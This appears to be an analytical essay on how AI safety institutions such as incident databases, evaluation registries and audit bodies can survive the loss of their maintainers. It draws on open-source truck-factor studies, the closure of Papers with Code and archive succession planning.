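# How AI safety institutions can survive the failure of their maintainers

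## What AI safety institutions keep, and how their maintainers fail

AI safety institutions are organisations and public records that gather, test or check facts about AI systems for people who cannot do so themselves. The main kinds are incident databases, evaluation registries, model registries and audit bodies. Most are young, and many depend on a few staff, a short grant or one government. Each has a maintainer, which is the person, team or organisation that keeps it running and can change its records or rules. Its dependents are the regulators, developers, researchers and others whose work or legal position relies on it. When a maintainer leaves, runs out of money or turns dishonest, dependents can lose anything from a convenient website to the standing of a safety certificate. How much they lose depends largely on arrangements made beforehand.

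### Four kinds of institution

An incident database is a curated collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. The best documented is the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started it in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, and later moved it to a dedicated organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative (McGregor, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Each report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, which editors attach to a numbered incident. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026), and an entry from 25 August is incident 1655 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

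Very few people do this work. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names three voting board members and two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, roughly half of the collection, and the next named contributor, a former editor, with 93. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. For the editing of this database, it is probably one. *AI Incident Monitoring*, a funding analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes AIAAIC, a similar repository, as "highly dependent on two individuals".

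The dependents are far more numerous. McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, companies and researchers among them. That list comes from a funding appeal, but some of the reliance is easy to confirm. MIT's *Incident View* uses a language model to classify the harms in the database's reports and their severity. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its figures from the database through Stanford's AI Index, so the chart's readers are two steps removed from the editors who decide what goes into it. If those editors stopped work, the chart would show fewer incidents, and readers could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

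An evaluation registry is a public record of tests, the models tested and the results. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, maintains one in its Benchmarking Hub, which researchers and journalists use to compare models from different developers. Meta closed a much larger record that it owned, Papers with Code, in 2025. The Partnership on AI (2026) has announced a related record, a Global AI Progress Hub, to document how organisations govern AI.

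A model registry lists AI models or systems, along with facts that their developers must or may disclose. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to set up and maintain one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National supervisors and the people affected by these systems will depend on it.

An audit body checks AI systems or developers against criteria and issues findings or certificates. METR, a nonprofit in California, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often with access that the developers grant, and developers cite its findings in their safety reports. Auditing also relies on a small pool of people. McGregor is also founding lead research engineer at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, so a single departure could weaken two institutions.

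### Records, service, authority and judgement

Four things have to outlive an AI safety institution's maintainer: records, a running service, authority and judgement. The records are the entries, their sources and their history. The running service is the website, the intake of new material and the downloads. Authority is control over names, keys and legal rights, which determines who may publish at the known address, sign a certificate, license the data or hold a confidential report. Judgement is the ability to decide what counts as an incident, a valid test or a pass. An institution can keep some of these and lose others, and the AI Incident Database illustrates the distinctions between them.

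The AI Incident Database's records are its safest part. Its terms of use, in force since August 2025, place the incidents, classifications and several related collections under a Creative Commons licence and offer them as downloadable snapshots. The code is also open, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page, and its developer instructions explain how to load a backup into a new database with one restore command. An outsider could therefore rebuild most of the collection without asking for permission. The licence excludes the full text of the reports, submissions still awaiting review, and images and videos. A successor would inherit summaries and links, but would need permission or a legal defence to republish the articles. If a link had also died, the successor would have a record of the incident without its evidence.

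Different people keep the service running. In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the code, while the Collaborative remained steward of the data (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024). The AI Incident Database's *RAIC Holds First All Hands Meeting* lists eight full-time and part-time staff in July 2022. All four engineers now work at the institute. Of the other four, only McGregor still holds a post. If the institute withdrew, the editors could go on judging incidents but would have nobody to repair the site. Without the editors, the engineers could keep the collection online for years, but it would become outdated. The engineering also depends on the priorities of the institute's parent organisation, UL Research Institutes, which appointed a new head of the institute in November 2026.

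The Collaborative keeps authority over the site, and its terms reserve the right to change or end it, temporarily or permanently, without notice. The open licence covers the data but not the domain name, which matters because researchers cite incidents by their web address. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, does so more than a dozen times. Even if someone put a perfect copy of the site at another address, those citations would still point to the old one.

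Judgement is the hardest thing to hand on. In slides, McGregor equates the 6,173 reports with "6,173 debates", and Paeth and colleagues show what the debates are about. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor has to decide whether the scandal is one incident or one for each family, and when it began and ended. A recommendation system that spreads false claims about an election may harm a society without any victim an editor could name.

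Atherton and McGregor (2026) have written down much of this judgement in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Their inclusion test has five criteria: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. These rules are defaults, and editors may depart from them when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair. Editors should briefly note departures that affect an incident's date or boundaries, which gives later editors some of the reasoning.

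A newcomer using the guide would probably decide most cases as the present editors do, but some differently. The evidence for this is limited. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on definitions and examples reduced, but did not eliminate, disagreement between annotators using one of the database's classification schemes. Expert classification also lags behind the collection of incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the two main schemes covered 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents, though the designers of the first scheme meant it partly as an illustration.

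One way to reduce the dependence on editors is to automate their work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also runs an incident monitor, and the summary in its entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) is labelled "AI generated". Such a monitor can keep adding entries after any one person leaves. However, on the same page the OECD asks readers not to report the contents as the official views of the organisation or its members, which leaves it unclear who vouches for the classification.

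The database has already moved once, from the Partnership on AI to the Collaborative, and all four things moved with it. Because the founder moved too, the transfer provides little evidence of what would happen if the founder and the lead editor were gone. That evidence has to come from older institutions.

### Three older kinds of institution

An open-source project develops software under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Its maintainers decide which changes to accept and control the accounts used to release new versions. If they vanish, other people can make a fork, a copy that continues under separate control. We Are Open Co-op's *How Open Source communities are evolving*, drawing on Nadia Asparouhova's book *Working in Public*, notes that the term "open source" describes how people distribute code, not how they produce it. A large company or a single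 volunteer may run the project. A project with few maintainers closely resembles an incident database, since both are public goods that a tiny staff maintains for many users they have never met. Many open-source projects have also failed publicly, so researchers can study how they failed.

A certificate authority issues the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Each certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and the authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities whose signatures they accept, and they can distrust an authority, meaning they stop accepting some or all of its certificates. They did this to the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, after intruders used it to issue false certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. An AI audit body also issues statements about things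 its dependents cannot inspect for themselves, and those statements have value only to the extent that dependents are willing to accept them.

A standards body, such as ISO or the European telecommunications body ETSI, brings companies, governments and experts together to agree on technical specifications, then publishes and revises the text. Audit criteria and incident definitions need this kind of upkeep. McGregor writes that an OECD reporting framework, which drew on the database's work, prompted incident standards at both ETSI and ISO. If a standards body dissolves, its documents remain readable and laws and contracts go on citing them, but nobody has the mandate to correct them.

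### How maintainers fail

When a maintainer leaves or dies, the institution first loses that person's judgement, and also loses authority if the accounts were in their name. When money runs out, the service usually stops before the records are affected. Misconduct, such as falsifying or deleting entries, makes even old records doubtful, because dependents no longer know which ones to believe. Capture, in which control passes to someone whose aims conflict with the institution's purpose, may leave the service looking healthier than before. When the mission changes, the organisation survives but its function may not; the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

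In the remaining case, the maintainer is still in post but cannot act, for lack of time, access or agreement with colleagues. This is hard to handle because there is no vacancy to fill and the outward signs are ambiguous. For example, the AI Incident Database's blog published roundups of new incidents monthly in early 2024, but has published them about every three months since late 2025. Atherton has written every one since March 2024. New incidents kept arriving, so the slower pace may only reflect a sensible choice about how to spend an editor's time.

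Andrew Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* offers a finer classification, with 28 kinds of death in seven groups. It is a practitioner's catalogue with few counts, so it shows how projects can die but is a poor guide to how often each kind of death occurs. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) surveyed the maintainers of 104 popular deprecated projects and identified nine reasons for failure. Surveys miss maintainers who have died or stopped answering messages. The table follows Nesbitt's groups, and the counterparts in the last column are hypothetical.

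| Group | Kind, and what happens in software | Counterpart in an AI institution |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer left | Ghost maintainer: silence, with no notice of closure | Incident database that stays online after its only editor stops |
| | Corporate orphan: a company disbands the team and keeps the project | Evaluation registry that a technology firm owns and no longer staffs |
| | Thesis orphan: the student graduates | Evaluation registry that began as a doctoral project |
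| | Funding cliff: the grant ends on schedule | Incident database that loses its paid editors |
| | Hired away: a new job ends the work | Audit body whose lead evaluator joins a developer |
| | Succession deadlock: willing successors lack publishing rights | Incident database whose domain belongs to someone unreachable |
| The maintainer is still there | Burnout plateau: small fixes continue, decisions stall | Incident database that leaves every hard case in the queue |
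| | Benevolent zombie: bots make every change | Automated incident database whose entries no human reads |
| | Custody battle: co-maintainers block each other | Audit body whose board splits over withdrawing a finding |
| | Tribal knowledge gone: nobody left understands the core | Evaluation registry whose staff cannot explain older scores |
| | Toxic gatekeeping: hostility drives helpers away | Incident database whose sole editor repels volunteers |
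| Sabotage and capture | Captured maintainer: a hostile newcomer gains control | Audit body in the hands of a developer's allies |
| | Protestware: maintainers break their own package | Incident database whose editor corrupts entries in protest |
| The release pipeline broke | Maintained-not-shipping: fixes exist, nobody can publish them | Model registry whose staff cannot update the public site |
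| | Unreleasable main: pending changes would disrupt every user | Incident database with a new definition it dares not apply to old entries |
| | Build archaeology: nobody can reproduce the published version | Evaluation registry that has the scores and has lost the test set-up |
| | Shadow-maintained: the real work happens in private | Model registry that is a rare extract from an internal list |
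| | Stranded major: most users stay on a neglected old version | Audit body whose clients hold certificates under old criteria |
| | Registry orphan: the package remains, its source is gone | Incident database whose source links are dead |
| Force majeure | Sanctions-stranded: export rules lock the maintainer out | Incident database whose editor loses access to a foreign host |
| | Takedown casualty: a legal claim removes the project | Incident database facing a copyright claim over report texts |
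| The world moved on | Platform-stranded: the code needs an obsolete system | Evaluation registry whose tests run only on retired software |
| | Transitive death: something the project relies on dies | Model registry that took risk ratings from a registry now closed |
| | API rug-pull: an outside service withdraws access | Evaluation registry that a developer cuts off from its models |
| | Superseded: nobody needs the function any more | Voluntary model registry after a law creates a compulsory one |
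| The project split | Fork limbo: rival copies, no winner | Two incident databases that number the same events differently |
| | Licence rug-pull aftermath: the licence closes, users stay on the old version | Incident database whose last open snapshot grows stale |
| | Open-core hollowing: the good work moves to a paid edition | Evaluation registry that keeps detailed results for clients |

In many of these cases a willing maintainer is still at work but lacks a password, a licence or a functioning supplier, so finding a new maintainer would not help. The sixth group has little to do with the maintainer, so even an institution with an excellent succession plan can fail when something it depends on fails.

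### Where the comparison is weak

When a program's maintainer fails, the main remedy is to copy the program. A fork does what the original did, and an old version often works for years without maintenance. Copying works less well for a register, which needs new entries to stay current. An incident database that stopped in 2024 would still be a reliable record of earlier incidents, but it would mislead readers about 2026. Once two groups add entries to separate copies of a register, the same incident number can also refer to two different events.

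Confidential reports are even harder for a successor to take over. Turri and Dzombak (2022) describe an American aviation system that stores over a million of them, from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. Those people confided in a particular recipient on particular terms. A successor could take over the files only if the law or those terms allowed it, and it would still have to persuade people to keep reporting. The AI Incident Database avoids this problem by using public sources, but it misses much of what companies know. McGregor argues that companies have reason not to share this information, since plaintiffs could obtain a written record of harms and use it in court. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require the most serious cases to be reported to authorities, but an outside group cannot simply download what an authority holds in confidence.

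Audit authority is harder still to copy. Anyone may reuse an auditor's published test software, but that does not give them access to a developer's unreleased models or oblige a regulator to accept their findings. Certificate authorities are the better comparison here. A thief can easily copy a signing key, since it is only data, but browser makers treat an unauthorised copy as grounds for rejecting the certificates that depend on the key.

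## How often maintainers leave and how often someone takes over

The best counts of departing maintainers come from open-source software. Most projects keep their whole history in a version control system, which records the author's name and the date for every saved change, or commit. A program can use that history to estimate which people a project depends on, then check whether they left. The share of projects that had lost all their core developers was 16% in one large sample and about 89% in another. Most of that gap comes from differences in which projects the researchers chose and what they counted as leaving.

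### Calculating a truck factor

The usual algorithm comes from *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* by Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016). It starts from the source files in a project's current version, ignores documentation and code copied in from elsewhere, and merges accounts that seem to belong to one person. For each file, it then gives every developer a degree of authorship (DOA):

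DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and is more than three quarters of the file's highest score, so a file can have several authors.

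Suppose Ines creates a file and makes four changes to it, and Karl then takes over. After Karl has made 12 changes, he scores 4.74 and Ines scores 4.22, so both count as authors. Ines stops counting as an author only when Karl makes his seventeenth change. The formula is slow to stop counting founders as authors, and six of the developers Avelino and colleagues surveyed objected to the results for this reason.

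In the last step, the algorithm repeatedly removes the person who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The number of people removed is the truck factor, and those people are the project's core developers. The result is an estimate of the smallest group whose loss would have this effect, because trying every combination of people would take too long.

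The half-way mark is an assumption, and not all developers accepted it. Among projects whose developers gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had correctly identified their main developers, but only 53% agreed that losing them would cause trouble. Most who disagreed thought someone else would take over.

The truck factor also depends heavily on which files one counts. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of installation recipes, which outsiders contribute, and 2 without them.

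### Departures from popular projects

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) ran this algorithm for each year in the history of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. It counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's newest one. It counted a project as surviving the loss of all its core developers if at least one new person later became a core developer.

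Their worked example is the project composer/satis, with pseudonyms for the people. In January 2015 it had one core developer, Alice. The calculation for January 2016 gave two, Alice and Bob, but Alice had made her last commit in August 2015 and Bob his in December, so the project lost its core team that December. By January 2017 Charlotte had done enough work to count as a core developer, so composer/satis survived. She must have been working on the project in between to build up her share of the files, but for about a year it had no active core developer.

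Of the 1,932 projects, 57% had a truck factor of one and another 25% had a truck factor of two. All the core developers left in 315 projects (16%), and 128 of those (41%) survived. A single new core developer kept 86% of the surviving projects going. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41%, all of them were newcomers, and the rest had both.

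Among projects that found a new core developer, 64% did so within a year of the loss and another 23% during the second year. Having many contributors did not seem to help. At the time of the loss, projects that survived had a median of 32 developers and those that did not had 47, though the difference was small in statistical terms.

### Why another count reached 89%

*Abandonment and Resilience* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) also used truck factors to study 36,464 projects. About 89% had lost their core team at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer. Together, these rates mean that about 65% of the projects had lost their core team and not replaced it. The same calculation gives about 10% for the 2019 sample.

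Avelino and colleagues chose their projects from the 500 most popular in each of six programming languages. Nourry and colleagues studied 19 times as many projects, so their sample had to include much less popular ones, with fewer users and smaller teams. Most of the projects in their sample depended on a single core developer.

The 2019 study by Avelino and colleagues excluded 338 projects with less than two years of activity. Some were merely new, but the filter also removed any project that stopped within two years, and Nourry and colleagues found that 70% of losses happen in a project's first three years. Avelino and colleagues also left out projects that openly described themselves as unmaintained.

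The 2019 definition also misses projects that everyone has abandoned. If Alice and Bob stop and nobody commits again, the project's newest commit is one of theirs, so the method records no departure. Nourry and colleagues instead checked whether core developers were active each year. That catches abandoned projects, but it can also count a team that took a year off as having left. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of dormant scientific software, cites earlier work in which core developers returned after long absences.

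This quirk probably explains only a small part of the gap. In their survey of failed projects, Coelho and Valente found that 13% of GitHub's 5,000 most popular projects had gone a year without a commit. Even if the 2019 method had missed every such project, adding them would raise its figure from 16% to less than 30%. This is a rough check because the samples differ in date and make-up, but it suggests that popularity and project size explain most of the gap.

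A third count falls between the two. *Core Developer Turnover in the Rust Package Ecosystem* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 36,991 packages written in the programming language Rust, each used by at least one other package. It defines core developers more simply, as the top contributors who together made 80% of the commits, leaving out anyone with less than 5%. 77.4% of the packages had one core developer. By June 2024, 56% of those had lost that person, and 27% of the packages with larger core teams had lost the whole team. About half of all the packages had no core developer left.

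None of these rates applies directly to an AI safety institution. The AI Incident Database, for example, has many dependents, like the popular projects, but one dominant editor, like a typical Rust package. Its planners would do better to assume that they will lose their core people than to rely on the 16% rate.

### Whether losing the core team is a crisis

Nourry and colleagues first released their study in 2024 as *Myth: The loss of core developers is a critical issue for OSS communities* (OSS stands for open-source software). The journal version has the same figures but a more neutral title, and its abstract describes core developers as "vital to a project's longevity". The change was sensible because losing a core team can do a lot of damage even though the figures show it is normal, and the recovery rate is only 27%.

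The best argument for calm is that many projects end because nobody needs them any more. Coelho and Valente's 104 failed projects gave these reasons, with a few projects giving more than one:

| Reason for failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor took its place | 27 |
| The project became obsolete | 20 |
| The main contributor lacked time | 18 |
| The main contributor lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
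| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Developers fell out | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| A company acquired it | 1 |

Another 17 developers in the survey said they had stopped because the software was finished. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on abandoned software, cites a similar result from a survey by Xia and colleagues, in which developers most often archived a project because an alternative had superseded it or because it had evolved into a successor. Users lose little when a maintainer leaves for these reasons.

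A better incident database can also replace an existing one, but the work can't be finished while AI systems keep causing harm. The reassuring cases, in which a project ends because it was replaced or completed, therefore apply only partly to incident databases. What happens when people still need the work matters more.

*Organizational Resilience* (Liao, 2025) has the strongest evidence on what happens to a project when a key member leaves abruptly. It covers 681 open-source organisations before and after such a departure. On average, activity fell by up to 0.8 standard deviations and stayed down for at least 30 months. Abrupt exits tend to follow events such as a new job or a new baby, so their timing should have little to do with how the project was faring. If that holds, the departures caused the fall in activity.

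Liao also looked at whether practices such as close collaboration and good discussion predicted resilience. None did by itself, but organisations whose members often worked on the same tasks were more resilient if those members also had broad experience or discussed problems well. He presents this as a pattern in the data and does not claim to prove that adopting these habits would help.

The Rust study suggests that a package is more likely to survive losing a core developer if it has another. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,128 packages that had lost their only core developer but had some minor contributors. Of these, 85.2% eventually stopped receiving maintenance, most of them immediately. The study set aside another 7,903 packages that had only ever had one developer, since losing that person ended the work. Including them raises the share that stopped to over 92%. Where a package had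 several core developers and the most active one left, 48.8% stopped. The median number of commits over 90 days fell from 29 to 13 in these packages, compared with 8 to 0 in the packages with one core developer.

Some of that difference must reflect the packages themselves, because software that attracts several core developers is usually busier and more useful to begin with. *The Walking Packages* (Freitas, Phifer and Fronchetti, 2026), a survival study of 810 robotics projects, estimates that 40.4% of projects with up to three contributors stay active for five years, against 82.7% of those with four to 18. That comparison has a similar problem, because projects that last longer have more time to collect contributors. The true benefit of a second core person is probably smaller than either comparison implies, but even a much smaller benefit would matter.

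Dependents tend to notice late when maintenance stops. Fan and colleagues found that, among Rust packages that rely on others, more than a third relied directly on one that was no longer maintained, and 64.1% did so directly or indirectly. When they asked 40 developers what they would do if an important contributor left such a package, 31 said they would keep using it until serious problems arose. That may be reasonable for a small, stable library, but it is a worse policy for anyone relying on a register, because missing entries do not produce an error message.

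### Who takes over

Avelino and colleagues wrote to the new core developers of the surviving projects and received 33 replies. Of the 30 who gave a view on whether the project had been at risk of ending, 18 agreed that it had and another five partly agreed. Seventeen said they got involved because they were using the software themselves, 11 because they wanted to contribute to open source, and only five to keep the project alive. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped.

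Lack of time was the barrier they mentioned most often (seven times). Five had struggled to get access to the main copy of the code, in several cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Four reported no barriers.

The people surveyed all succeeded, so the survey almost certainly understates the obstacles. In five of the failed projects that Coelho and Valente studied, volunteers offered to join as core developers, but the owners either did not answer or did not accept. One owner wanted to see a roadmap first. Two other projects did find new maintainers, who then made only minor changes.

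The right to copy the code didn't help much either. The failed projects had a median of 400 forks, or copies, but most forks are backups or places to prepare a small change. In three quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had 13 or fewer stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Only two forks became successful projects in their own right, one of them at Google.

Coelho and Valente also traced 348 popular projects that had nearly stopped, with five or fewer commits in a year. The following year, 182 of them stopped and 35 showed signs of recovery, including 14 that did so after attracting new core developers.

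The most likely successor at an AI safety institution is therefore someone who already uses its work, has contributed to it before and can get access. It is less clear how many such people exist. Researchers who download incident data have less immediate reason to step in than programmers who depend on a library with bugs, because they can often use last year's copy. They would also have to learn a body of rules and precedents before becoming editors. Registers may well be rescued spontaneously less often than software projects, where the observed rates are 27% to 41%.

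### Applying the measure to an incident database

The calculation works for any collection whose history records who did what. For example, a hypothetical database might have 1,000 incidents and five editors, where the main editor of a record is the person who admitted it and decided its classification.

| Editor | Records as main editor | Of these, added in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 420 | 170 |
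| Owen | 210 | 0 |
| Priya | 150 | 20 |
| Samuel | 120 | 10 |
| Yusuf | 100 | 0 |

If Marta leaves, 58% of the records still have their main editor. If Owen leaves too, the share drops to 37%, so the truck factor is 2. But Owen has added nothing for a year and may already be gone. Marta accounts for 85% of the past year's records, so the truck factor for that year is 1. A funder or regulator needs this lower figure because it is based on who keeps the collection going now rather than on who built it.

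The half-way threshold can also mislead. Atherton added about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a few dozen records could move the database's truck factor between 1 and 2 without any change in who does the work. Publishing each contributor's share alongside the truck factor is safer.

Duplicate accounts inflate the result. If Marta had split her work equally between two accounts, the invented database would score 3. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) computes a similar measure for 189.9 million software projects and points out that merging duplicate identities cannot raise the number. Crediting records to the members of the public who submitted them would inflate the result far more, as the recipes did for Homebrew.

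Automation can also make a count overstate what people know. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated what would happen in 24 popular projects if ChatGPT had written some of each developer's lines. They assumed that people learn less from code they paste in than from code they write. Most scenarios measurably changed the estimates of expertise or the truck factor. The same may be true of an editor who approves summaries drafted by a language model. If so, the count would overstate how well Marta knows her 420 records.

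A count of records also gives every record equal weight. If Marta decided the 30 hardest cases, which other editors use as precedents, the collection would lose more than 42% of its judgement when she left. Having a second editor work through her records would reduce that loss. If Priya, Samuel and Yusuf each became joint main editor of 140 of them, the truck factor would rise from 2 to 3, and all her records would still have an editor after she left.

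Editing records jointly doesn't give more people the access needed to publish them. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) notes that a popular package can have many contributors but only one maintainer able to accept changes and publish new versions. If only Marta can publish to the database's website, the database has a truck factor of 1 for publishing, however evenly the editors share the records.

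Finally, the truck factor measures one institution at a time. *Modeling interconnected social and technical risks* (2024) notes that the same people maintain several Rust libraries, so one departure can weaken many at once. In its model, a library's chance of failure rises when its developers leave and when something it relies on fails. The model identifies important libraries that a map of technical links alone would miss. Separate truck factors for an incident database and an audit body would likewise miss anyone who, like McGregor, has a role in both.

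## Keeping the records when the organisation is gone

Most projects that lose their core team never find a new one, so an institution's records need a way to survive without a successor. For example, in July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, a large public registry of machine learning evaluation results. Most of the data survived, but researchers lost the service that kept it current and easy to search.

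### The closure of Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018. The site linked research papers to their code and ranked the papers' results on leaderboards, each covering one task, one dataset and one metric. According to a Coursera overview, researchers added papers and scores themselves, so the site needed no central editorial team.

Facebook, now Meta, bought Papers with Code in December 2019. The founders said they joined "to further accelerate our growth", according to DevClass. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the sale came with a public promise that the site would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". The following April, Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) still described it as free and community-driven. Codesota runs a rival registry that it advertises as the successor,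 so it has a reason to stress what users lost.

A promise to keep a resource open and free does not cover what happens when the owner loses interest. When Papers with Code closed, eight of the ten software repositories on its GitHub page had not been updated for more than a year. A commenter who says he handled the acquisition and then managed the founders' team wrote in 2026 that Meta had "let the original community resource rot".

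Users got no warning that the site would close. On 24 and 25 July they met server errors and garbled text, Codesota reports. A day later their bookmarks opened the project's GitHub page, cqsyf wrote in a forum post, *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*. cqsyf could find no official notice or blog post. On 25 July, Julien Chaumond, chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site. The old address soon led to Hugging Face's list of trending papers, which has no comparable set of leaderboards.

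Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, a community-maintained copy on the company's site, preserves about 576,000 papers, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 datasets, 8,730 methods and 2,250 evaluation tables. Hugging Face notes that the files date from the end of July, so someone saved them within about a week of the closure. That speed may have mattered because, although Papers with Code had long offered its full dataset through a GitHub repository, the download links in the repository's introduction, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, pointed to the site's own domain. If Meta had switched off that file server before anyone made a copy, the links would have been useless.

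The leaderboards stopped accepting new results. Programs that fetched papers, datasets and scores through the interface described in Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) stopped working. Citations of individual leaderboards led to a page about something else, which can mislead a reader more than an error message would.

Several groups have since tried to fill the gap. The data has a Creative Commons licence, so anyone can reuse it if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. A company called Wizwand built its first product directly on the data. In February 2026 the company rebuilt the way it compares results, because two papers can use the same name for different versions of a dataset, a problem that was hidden in the old tables and in any copies of them.

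Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched the revival closest to the original in June 2026, announcing it under the username nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026). He uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, starting with prominent papers. For now he checks the results himself, so the new site has a truck factor of one for checking. It has its own programming interface, but at a .co address instead of the original .com, so old links and programs do not reach it.

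### What makes records recoverable

Papers with Code shows the value of complete exports and an open licence. Anyone trying to rescue the records also needs documented formats, stable identifiers and, ideally, an existing copy in an independent archive. The AI Incident Database does well on most of these.

The AI Incident Database's exports are downloadable snapshots. Atherton and McGregor list these as a support for recovery but warn that a snapshot may lag behind the live site. If the site vanished, a successor would lose whatever the editors had added since the last snapshot, which could be hundreds of incidents if snapshots were yearly, but at most a week's work if they were weekly. A snapshot of the main database may also omit images and blog posts. The introduction to the project's code, *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, lists separate outside services for both. It also lists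 one for search, but a successor could rebuild the search index from the database.

A site can be heavily used without anyone having a good copy of it. McGregor reports that in November 2025 the site transferred as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database would. Much of that was probably people and programs opening individual pages, which doesn't give anyone a complete copy.

The licence on the records matters most in an emergency, when someone trying to save them has no time to ask for permission and may find nobody to ask. The AI Incident Database's open licences give that permission in advance, but they don't cover the text of the source articles.

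A successor needs documentation to understand what the entries mean. For example, an incident's date in the database is normally the day the harmful event happened. If editors cannot establish that, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, or as a last resort the publication date of the article they started from. A researcher who had the dates without these rules could mistake a burst of lawsuits for a burst of accidents. The rules are in the editors' guide, so an archive should store a copy of it with each snapshot.

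Identifiers let people find the same record in a different copy. The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents, and unlike a web address, an incident's number stays the same if the collection moves. When editors merge two records, they redirect the retired number to the surviving one. A successor would need that list of redirects as well as the incidents, or readers couldn't follow citations of the retired numbers. Some archives use persistent identifiers such as DOIs, which an outside service directs to a record's current location, but someone still needs the right to update that location.

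The database's maintainers cannot supply an independent copy by themselves. The classifications at MIT would help someone check a reconstruction, but they could not replace the full records. A university library that automatically collected each snapshot would be a better safeguard, as long as the library lasted.

### How archives plan for their own end

Archives close too. *Hope for the Best, Plan for the Worst* (Recker, Pegelow and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Strecker and colleagues, which found that 191 research data repositories in an international directory, or 6.2% of those listed, had shut down by January 2023. Only 44% of the closed repositories said they had moved their data elsewhere. Most gave no reason for closing, but the known reasons were usually a reorganisation, a completed mission or a loss of funding. Even an established archive may have little time to react.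 Britain's Arts and Humanities Data Service got less than 12 months' notice that it would lose all its funding.

CoreTrustSeal, a nonprofit that certifies data repositories, requires them to show that they have considered and documented ways to keep their holdings safe and accessible through organisational change (CoreTrustSeal, 2026). The documents for this requirement, R03 (Continuity of Service), should cover options for moving the work to another repository, including the services for depositors and users. All of CoreTrustSeal's requirements are mandatory and have equal weight. Dataverse's *R03. Continuity of Access* quotes guidance on an earlier version of R03, under which repositories were expected to provide evidence about governance more than technology, so a good backup system would not have been enough.

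Auditors applying ISO 16363, a stricter standard, look for signed agreements with successors, money in reserve, and an escrow deposit of the software and information needed to rebuild the repository. APTrust's *3.1.2.1 Succession, contingency, escrow plans* adds that an informal plan for where the data would go is not enough.

Certification shows that a repository had a plan when reviewers looked at it, but not that another organisation could carry the plan out. Certificates also lapse. ADP (2025), Slovenia's social science data archive, counted 263 repositories that had held a CoreTrustSeal certificate at some point, of which 133 still had a valid one in November 2025. Once a certificate lapses, depositors can no longer assume that anyone has reviewed the archive's plan recently, though the archive may still be open. Recker and colleagues quote one auditor who doubted that many repositories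 had a plan at all.

Recker and colleagues spent two and a half years developing a more practical tool, the German Network of Educational Research Data's *Template for preparing a cessation plan* (2026), which CoreTrustSeal has endorsed. A repository that may close and one that may take over its data each fill in part of the template, then compare answers. The questions cover which datasets to save first, whether depositors' contracts allow a transfer, how large the files are, and whether the new host could enforce the same access rules. The editors of an incident database could answer most of these questions in a few days, but some of the answers may be impossible to find after the editors have left.

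### How many copies are enough

Any archive can fail, so important records should be kept in several. Suppose three archives each have a copy, and each has a 0.1 chance of losing it in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that all three copies are lost that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If there is also a 0.02 chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, the total chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is about 21 times as high.

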